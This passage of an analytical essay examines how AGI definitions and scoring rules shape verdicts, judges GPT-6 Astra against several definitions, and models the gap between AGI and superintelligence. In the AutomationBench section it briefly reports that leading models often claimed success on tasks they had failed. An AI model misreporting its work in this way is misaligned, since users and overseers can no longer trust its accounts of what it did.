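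Fourati starts from 58% because the first version of *A Definition of AGI* contained an addition error. Its summary table listed five points for GPT-5's working memory, but the scores for the parts were 2, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to four. The later version corrects the total to 57%, which would lower Fourati's overall score by only about half a point.

A bigger problem is that the score at *p* = 0 is 16%, when the geometric mean should be 0. Fourati replaced every zero with 0.000001 to keep the calculation stable. This floor does affect the scores, although Fourati described it as too small to do so. With a floor of 0.01, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its overall score about 36%. With true zeros, the figures would be 0 and about 22%. We can't tell from the tests which floor is right, because a score of zero means only that GPT-5 did not do well enough to earn a point.

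To support the measure, Fourati compares it with results on hard reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 solved about 18% and 10% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, both closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 got about 6% on another benchmark, close to its overall score of 7%. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, and because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzles are, so an easier set could have matched the 58%.

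The argument about dependence is better, but it applies to some tasks more than others. Someone who forgets everything overnight could still prove a theorem in an afternoon but could not manage a year-long project. Using a single value of *p* means counting a missing ability as equally damaging to both tasks.

The table compares the rules. For the share of tasks passed, each of the 47 component abilities that *A Definition of AGI* scores separately counts as a task, and the model passes those on which it earned full marks.

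| Rule | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten abilities | 27% | 57% |
| Share of 47 components with full marks | 21% | 45% |
| Fourati's measure, from the first-version scores | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean, without a floor | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest of the ten abilities | 0 | 0 |

### "Most tasks"

Google DeepMind's five-level scale requires a system to reach a given skill level on a share of tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call a system a Competent AGI if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An Expert AGI must reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults and an Exceptional AGI the 99th, while a superintelligence must outperform everyone.

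By this rule, a system can be an AGI despite some weaknesses. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 had reached the Competent level on some tasks, including short essays and simple programs. They rated the models Emerging overall, one level lower, because the models were still at that level on most tasks.

Morris and colleagues do not say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others and we still consider them generally intelligent. They also leave open whether a system must pass certain tasks regardless of its overall score. Learning new skills is the obvious candidate, because they call it essential to generality.

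Their instructions for testing can produce conflicting verdicts on the same system. They write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, an evaluator need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But they also say that a system can be assumed to have the required generality if it passes the majority of a suitable benchmark. A system that passes 95% of the benchmark but fails some ordinary tasks in the other 5% would be an AGI by the second test and not by the first. An evaluator who uses this scale should therefore decide what share of tasks a system must pass, and which tasks, if any, are compulsory, before seeing the results.

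### A profile without a total

A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties but does not produce a total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

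Evaluators would give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and work out what percentage of this sample the system beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues do not set a pass mark for AGI, but they write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence, which is the lowest-score rule again. They say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

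Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is much rarer than scoring above it on one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven. A system that just passed this test would have a more even profile than most people, though its score on each faculty would be unremarkable.

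The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Several faculties do not yet have good tests, and Burnell and colleagues mention large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced Google's framework on 17 March 2026 and launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Whether human tests work on machines

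Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on one kind of puzzle will probably do well on others that the test leaves out. An AI's test scores support the same kind of inference only if its abilities are also correlated.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such correlations in published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Krakauer treated the models like people taking a set of intelligence tests and measured how much of the variation in their scores a single common factor could explain. In people, that share is typically 40–60%.

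For models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For models released since September 2024, when developers began training models specifically for reasoning, one factor explained 64%. This suggests models' abilities have become more specialised. But the first group has eight models and the second only four, and Krakauer describes such results as provisional.

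High correlations also have a simpler explanation than general intelligence. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and developers train them on similar data and aim for the same benchmarks. Krakauer cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a strong common factor too but preferred to speak of "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the models' scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge much more than the ability to solve new problems.

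None of the four benchmarks tests long-term memory, hearing or vision. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy person. A model's mathematical skill therefore does little to predict whether it can remember a conversation from the day before. *A Definition of AGI* partly allows for this by giving on-the-spot reasoning no extra weight. Such reasoning strongly predicts other abilities in people, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that it does in AI.

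Tests designed for people can also miss abilities that most people share. A question that almost every adult answers correctly does not distinguish between adults, so a test designer has little reason to include it. An AI may lack these abilities, so Burnell and colleagues want to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) raises a more radical doubt, that applying a theory of biological minds to language models may be a category error. This would be a serious problem for explaining how a model thinks. It matters less for deciding whether the model can do a task, because a model that recalls an address the next day has recalled it, whatever the mechanism. But the evaluator cannot assume that the model will also remember a story without testing that separately.

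### Weights and categories

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability equal weight to favour breadth and stay neutral about which abilities matter most, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5's score, 57% with equal weights, would rise to 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, and fall to 52% if reasoning, working memory and memory storage counted double instead.

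Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows the right ones, but the result still depends on how someone divides abilities into categories. An ability split into more categories counts for more. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed the same weight as reasoning, and without the speed category, GPT-5's average would be 60%. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

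The lowest score does not depend on the weights, but it is even more sensitive to how abilities are divided into categories. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues put both under memory, with a separate faculty for learning. If the AGI Score combined the two into one ability, GPT-5 would score 20% on it. Its average would rise only to 61%, but its lowest score would rise from 0 to 20% and its geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

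Splitting categories has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored zero on 18 of the 47 components. When Fourati recalculated each ability as the geometric mean of its components, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%. Its auditory processing score fell from 60% to almost nothing, mainly because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. If the categories were split finely enough, almost any system or person would score zero on at least one.

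Using an existing theory makes it harder to choose categories that favour a particular system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the ten-part structure comes from earlier research on people, so nobody can quietly narrow it after seeing a model's results. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose the weights and adapt the tests for AI, and the paper recommends that evaluators disclose such choices.

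### Whether tools can make up for a missing ability

GPT-5's zero for memory storage also depends on what counts as part of the system. Many AI products can save notes, search old conversations or load large collections of documents into the model's context window, the text it can consider at once. *A Definition of AGI* treats these methods as workarounds that hide a weakness, and its evaluators switch off external tools for many tests. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that very long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and do not work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

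An essay from October 2025, *a bad definition of agi*, objects that the line between an ability and a workaround is arbitrary. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step is using its skill with text to make up for weak logic, but Hendrycks and colleagues allowed GPT-5 to do this. The essay also describes a hypothetical AI made of four parts that are each stupid alone but together are as intelligent as a person. An evaluator who switched off some of them would conclude that the AI was not an AGI.

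Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools. Developers often do not reveal how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A test of the bare model would also not show how the product performs in use. They admit that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools.

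If AGI is defined by competence at tasks, evaluators should test the whole system, including its tools. An office worker who keeps good notes is competent at remembering clients' preferences, and an AI that does the same should get the same credit. But the tools must work for as long as the task lasts. A file of notes that helps an AI for an afternoon may be useless after three months if it has grown too long or contradictory. Evaluators can check this only with long tests. Switching off the tools is still useful for finding out why a system fails.

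Allowing or banning tools can change a score more than the choice of weights does. Fourati calculated the effect of raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% while leaving its other scores unchanged. On the first-version scores, the ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean, with Fourati's floor for zeros, would rise from 16% to 55%. If GPT-5 reached that 30% by using a notes file, an evaluator who allowed the file and one who banned it would get similar averages but very different measures of how balanced the system was.

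## Judging a real system, with GPT-6 Astra as the example

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can answer questions and operate ordinary software. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified as AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

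Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", a response quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Other people can still supply the definitions and look at the evidence. One way to do so has five steps:

1. Choose the definitions before looking at the results.
2. Say what the system is: the model alone, or the model with memory and tools.
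3. List the abilities that nobody has tested.
4. Look for ordinary tasks that the system fails.
5. Give a separate verdict for each definition.

### Fixing the definition first

Huang's statements show how easily the standard for AGI can change when nobody fixes it in advance. According to Fortune (2026), he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AI had already achieved AGI. Fridman had proposed an unusual standard, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. In September Huang gave no standard, and he credited the arrival of AGI to a model that OpenAI had not yet released in March.

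Huang also had money at stake. Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This is a good reason to judge his claim by a definition that somebody else wrote earlier, though it does not make the claim false.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people will come to believe, so no test of Astra could refute his claim. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed AGI as at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

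Marcus had already published a test on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks and agreed that AI systems able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks and agreed to let a panel of judges decide.

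- Four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing a short biography without inventing facts, and learning a new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- Four are at the limits of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

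A system that does all six easier tasks must still do two of the four hardest to pass. Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether an AI matches a typical person, since hardly anyone could pass.

Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then switched to the bet. But the bet is about ten months older than that definition, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to Astra. He did choose between two existing tests after the results came out, which an evaluator who fixes the definition in advance cannot do.

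### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely repeated number about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves, and plan a way to finish each level.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with this baseline.

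ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can see, remember and use.

The main difference was memory. OpenAI had studied ARC Prize's standard harness in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI changed two settings so the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of anything too long to keep. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

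Astra scored 99.9% with these two features and 62.7% without them. The features made more difference than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness.

A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol as the proper comparison.

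ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. Astra built maze solvers, planners and small libraries for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, so this result cannot show that Astra matches them.

Astra may have beaten the typical tester even on the standard harness. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average person scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on a different set of games, so the comparison is rough. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

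ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thinks the main remaining gap is invention. Knoop plans to make that the focus of the next version of the test.

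Other companies caught up within weeks. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list uses Astra's higher score, so the newer scores probably also come from the more generous kind of harness. The list includes no verdicts on AGI, but anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of ARC-AGI-3 should call these three AGIs too.

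### Abilities nobody has tested

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. This is reasonable for conversation, since Astra is unlikely to have lost that ability, but it is still an assumption.

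The AGI Society also warns against giving Astra credit for what other systems did. In the same week, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. This is good evidence on the last of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, but to pass that task an AI must do the same for 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

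The most important gap is learning over a long period, which Shane Legg listed first among AI's weaknesses. Brockman also considers it essential. He told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs, however its memory works. He was impressed by how far models had got just by writing notes to themselves.

Astra can keep notes in OpenAI's coding tool and search earlier parts of its work. But the long table of launch results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't include a test of learning a job over weeks or months, which would be the most relevant evidence by Brockman's standard. The closest test measures how well a model finds details in very long texts, and Astra scored 96.3% at the greatest length.

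Researchers are starting to build such tests. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which came out a month after Astra, gives an AI a series of connected professional assignments and measures its work as experience accumulates from one to the next. OpenAI's table also has no tests of hearing or social understanding, which appear in the lists of human abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues.

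### Ordinary tasks it fails

Three of OpenAI's results come from tests of computer work. The table compares them with the ARC scores.

| Test | What the AI does | What the score counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Learns unfamiliar games | Efficiency compared with people | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's features | Learns unfamiliar games | Efficiency compared with people | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% |
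| OSWorld 2.0 | Completes long tasks on a computer | Partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Carries out business tasks across several apps | Fully correct tasks only | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Does professional work in many industries | Not stated by OpenAI | 53.6% | 59.3% |

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark of 108 tasks and estimates that the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the AI has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against email and bank records, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A new email arrives halfway through and changes what the AI has to do.

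OpenAI labels Astra's 72.6% a partial score, so it is not the share of tasks that Astra finished. It covers only the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. If all checkpoints counted equally, a system that passed 20 out of 27 on every task would score 74% without finishing any task.

Earlier models scored much higher on partial credit than on full completion. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% in partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Like other models, it could use the software well enough, but it lost track of instructions, missed new information, guessed when it should have asked, and did not check its work. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at asking questions and keeping to earlier instructions. OpenAI's launch table does not give the share of OSWorld tasks that Astra fully completed.

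*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) gives no partial credit, because businesses do not want half-finished work. In a typical task, two meetings clash, and the AI must look up which has priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with the correct meeting numbers. The best model scored 9.9% in April. Astra scored 41.4% in September, a big improvement, but still failed nearly three tasks in five. The leading models in April often made their failures worse by reporting success. Opus did so in 72% of its failures and Gemini in 91%.

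Failing ordinary office tasks would count heavily against Astra under a definition based on what typical people can do. But Shepard and Salimans deliberately made these tasks hard for models by adding misleading records and obscure rules. The AI also has to find the right commands among about 500 that programs use to communicate with each other, while an office worker would just open the apps. Shepard and Salimans checked that the tasks were solvable by giving models hints, but they do not compare the scores with those of office workers, who might score well below 100%.

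Agents' Last Exam covers the widest range of work. More than 250 industry experts helped create over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, all outside physical industries. In June, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reported that AI systems fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. OpenAI reports a score of 59.3% for Astra but doesn't specify the mix of tasks or whether the score includes partial credit.

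A better test under OpenAI's charter would compare Astra with people who do economically valuable work. GDPval, described in *ShellBench* (2026), is one such test. Experts compare work by models with work by professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. OpenAI's launch table does not include a GDPval score for Astra.

The table includes an independent index that combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2 on it, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was much better than Sol at new games and business software but hardly better on this broader measure, so it is hard to see why the line for AGI should fall between the two.

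### A verdict for each definition

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median human on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Beats the typical person at mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzle games | Probably passes |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No launch test of learning a job over months | Not shown |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Needs full marks on all ten abilities, including long-term memory | Not shown |
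| OpenAI's charter | Fails many office tasks, with no comparison against paid workers | Not shown |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it | As efficient as people in one kind of game | Not shown |
| Eight of the ten tasks in the 2024 bet | Needs at least two of the four hardest | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers (Grace and colleagues) | Cannot do physical work | Fails |

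A verdict of "not shown" is weaker than "fails". Astra might turn out to learn a new job as well as a typical employee does, which would give it a strong claim to be a minimal AGI, but the evidence from September does not settle whether it can.

The median-human definition is the only one GPT-6 Astra probably meets, and a system can meet it while doing specialised work badly. GPT-5.6 Sol might well have met it too, in which case Huang's announcement came late.

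Experts who looked at the same model also disagreed, mostly because they defined AGI differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI came with the first language models, because mastering language makes an unlimited range of tasks possible. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from much less text than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. But most people lack Goertzel's abilities, so a system that can do what he does, and faster, is already well above the typical person.

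Bauschard, who writes about education, considered several definitions and settled on the label "proto-AGI". In November, Ethan Mollick similarly judged that Claude Fable 5.2 almost met his standard for AGI.

### Is AGI a milestone?

These mixed verdicts could be a reason to give up on the threshold. In 2025, during a similar debate about OpenAI's o3 model, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb. When the bomb exploded, everyone could see that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war at once.

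Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property. They do not think any particular level of capability has special significance, so nobody will be able to observe the moment when AI becomes AGI. They also expect the economic effects to take decades, as with electricity and computers, because businesses must develop products, train staff and reorganise. If they are right, nobody has a reason to act just because a company announces that it has built AGI.

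They think the definitions multiply because people care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by what a system can do. The same system can have very different effects depending on how and where people use it, so nobody can tell at release whether it will transform the economy.

Some of what happened in September 2026 fits this argument. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, although he had originally predicted one big moment. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that financial markets did not react to Huang's announcement. Their lack of reaction is weak evidence, because investors may have disbelieved Huang or already expected AI this capable.

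Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. A model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that, as a result, OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety tests and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

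This is a problem for the claim that no level of capability has special significance. But the threshold that mattered was for one dangerous skill, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to act if Astra had been incompetent at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that people should watch for thresholds in specific dangerous skills and ignore AGI.

One defence of the broader term uses a comparison by Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher. Someone driving to the Bay Area from the other side of the country does not need to know exactly where it begins. Near the end of the drive, "the Bay Area" is too vague a destination, and the driver has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, but the Bay Area is still a real place. Similarly, "AGI" was a clear enough goal when every AI was far from it, and its definition was always likely to blur as systems got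 close.

Irving's comparison is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can observe the threshold, because a region with a fuzzy border can still have places that are clearly inside or outside it. It is clear that GPT-4 was not an AGI by most definitions, and that a system that passed every test in the table above would be. The comparison is no answer to the point about effects, because a driver can arrive in a region without anything else changing.

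It does not justify Huang's announcement either. A friend in Oakland can't work out when to expect a driver who phones to say "I'm in the Bay Area." Likewise, no one can work out from "AGI has arrived" whether the system can learn a job, run a business or do AI research. The announcement also gives no fixed date from which to measure the time to superintelligence, because that period had probably begun by September 2026 under the median-human definition but had not begun under Grace and colleagues' definition.

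## Why the first AI to match humans at everything would exceed them at most things

One argument for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI draws on the definition of AGI, while most others are predictions about research, computing power or money. If an AI must reach human level at every skill to count as AGI, and its skills are uneven, its weakest skill reaches that level last. By then its other skills have had extra years to improve, so most are already above human level.

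AI Impacts argues in its page on human-level AI that the first machine to be at least as good as a person at each mental skill would be much better at many of them, so it might seem "very super-human" instead of human-level. The page dates from January 2014 and was last revised in 2022. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, used the same paragraph in September 2014 in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to Bostrom's book. Both versions include a figure captioned as an example of how the first "human-level" AI may surpass people in many ways. The argument predates large language models, so it was not based on their uneven results.

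The AI Impacts page also considers a looser definition, under which an AI is human-level if it can compete with a person overall, even if it lacks some human skills. But a machine can be worth as much as a person without any of the abilities that make AGI interesting. For example, a company may already be willing to pay more for a microscope than for a worker.

Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, but they base this on the strengths of current models, not on their definition. Their definition requires human-level performance on most tasks rather than all of them, so their AGI could still be weak at some.

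A definition can also make AGI superhuman through breadth alone. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as AI that performs at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks. No human can do this, so such an AI would outclass every individual even if it never beat the best expert at anything. *A Definition of AGI* avoids this by testing abilities that a single well-educated person often has, rather than the combined skills of all such people. Chace's *The road to superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive task an adult can, which means it arrives at the same time as strict AGI.

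### Ten skills that improve at the same speed

Suppose an AI has ten skills. In year 0, its strongest skill is 1 unit below human level, the next is 2 units below, and so on to the weakest, 10 units below. Each skill improves by 1 unit a year. Let ASI mean that every skill is at least 3 units above human level.

| Year | Skills at or above human level | Weakest skill | Strongest skill | Milestone |
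|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −1 | |
| 6 | 6 | −4 | +5 | AGI, if it means most skills |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | +9 | AGI, if it means every skill |
| 13 | 10 | +3 | +12 | ASI |

In year 10, the weakest skill reaches human level and the other nine are already above it. The time from AGI to ASI is 7 years if AGI means human level at most skills, and 3 years if it means human level at every skill. The AI develops the same way in both cases, and the interval is shorter under the strict definition because that definition dates AGI four years later.

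Those four years matter less when the threshold for ASI is higher. If ASI required every skill to be 30 units above human level, the two intervals would be 34 and 30 years. A strict definition of AGI therefore makes a large difference to the interval only when the threshold for ASI is fairly low.

In year 10, seven of the ten skills are already 3 or more units above human level. The AI is still three years from superintelligence, because its weakest skill has to gain all 3 units and improves by one unit a year. The strong skills can shorten the wait only if they help to improve the weak one, for example if an AI that is good at programming speeds up research on memory. Whether that would happen depends on how AI research works and can't be deduced from the definition of AGI.

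The definition of ASI can vary in the same way. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the surveys Bostrom reports asked about a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". If ASI requires most skills, rather than all, to be at least 3 units above human level, it arrives in year 9.

| | ASI means most skills (year 9) | ASI means every skill (year 13) |
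|---|---|---|
| **AGI means most skills (year 6)** | 3 years | 7 years |
| **AGI means every skill (year 10)** | ASI comes 1 year before AGI | 3 years |

In 2014, one member of the reading group predicted that superintelligence would come before human-level machine intelligence, because an AI with a decisive advantage would not need every human skill. The prediction makes sense if the standard for AGI covers more skills than the standard for superintelligence.

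The AI never resembles a person during these thirteen years, because its best skill is always 9 units ahead of its worst. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider criticises the common assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. Schneider describes "savant" systems that leapfrog people in some areas while remaining far below them in others. *Four Phases of AGI* treats human level as a blurry band, which could be wide or narrow. In the model, the AI takes nine years to cross this band, from year 1, when its first skill reaches human level, to year 10, when its last one does.

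### When developers work on the weak skills

Skills are unlikely to improve at the same speed, partly because developers choose what to work on. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick argues that AI companies concentrate on "reverse salients", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for single problems that hold back a whole technical system. Mollick says models' mathematical ability improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to direct effort toward bottlenecks too. If AI does most cognitive work cheaply, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and companies have more reason to automate them.

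The ten skills in the model together gain 10 units a year. Suppose developers instead spend all their effort on whichever skills are weakest, and a unit of improvement takes the same effort for every skill. The skills start a total of 55 units below human level, so all ten reach it at the same time, after 5.5 years. The first AGI is then not superhuman at any skill. It arrives on the same date whether AGI requires human-level competence at most skills or at every skill, and ASI follows three years later.

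If developers redirect only half their effort, strict AGI arrives after about 5.8 years, and the strongest skill is about 1.9 units above human level instead of 9. The size of the lead therefore depends on how developers divide their effort and how uneven the skills were at the start.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure whether the gaps are closing. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model's score is above or below the human average. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results, so it is zero for a model whose result is the same on every task.

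They illustrate the index with two Google models and two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the expert average in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the expert average in mathematics and 0.47 above the human average on the puzzles. The weaker skill improved about five times as much as the stronger one, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Even so, when the weaker skill passed the human average, the stronger one was already far above the expert average, as AI Impacts would have predicted.

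Two tests are too few to tell whether AI is becoming less jagged overall. The index also has a ceiling, which Morris and colleagues set at three standard deviations in their example. An AI at five standard deviations would count the same as one at three, so the index could fall while the strongest skills improved rapidly. Some weak skills have not improved, such as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

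### When the last skill slows down or stops

Now suppose that all ten skills improve by one unit a year, but the weakest stops improving for good when it reaches human level. Strict AGI arrives in year 10 as before, but ASI never arrives, because one skill never gets 3 units above human level. By year 20, the other nine skills are between 11 and 19 units above it. Many people would call this system superintelligent anyway, and under a definition that required only nine of the ten skills, it would be ASI from year 12.

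If AI's weakest skill stops improving just below human level, AI never reaches AGI in the strict sense. Mollick takes this possibility seriously and suggests that AI could become extremely smart without ever matching people at everything they do. He contrasts his view with a widely shared drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which AI's abilities grow while human abilities stay roughly the same, until AI surpasses people even at its weakest skills. This would happen if every skill kept improving, but the drawing is not evidence that they all will.

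A skill could also improve slowly without stopping. If the weakest one improves by half a unit a year from the start, it reaches human level in year 20 and is 3 units above it in year 26, so the interval from strict AGI to ASI is 6 years instead of 3. A forecaster who used the average speed of all ten skills would expect about 3.2 years. This kind of error is likely in practice, since the last skill to reach human level may well be last because it improves slowly.

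The definition can therefore explain why someone who uses a strict version of AGI expects a shorter wait between AGI and superintelligence. It gives no reason to expect superintelligence any earlier, or to think that the weakest skill will keep improving after it reaches human level. Even the conclusion that the first AGI would exceed people at most things depends on the fact that AI skills do not usually stop improving at human level. If they all did, the first AGI would be no better than people at anything.

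### One slow step

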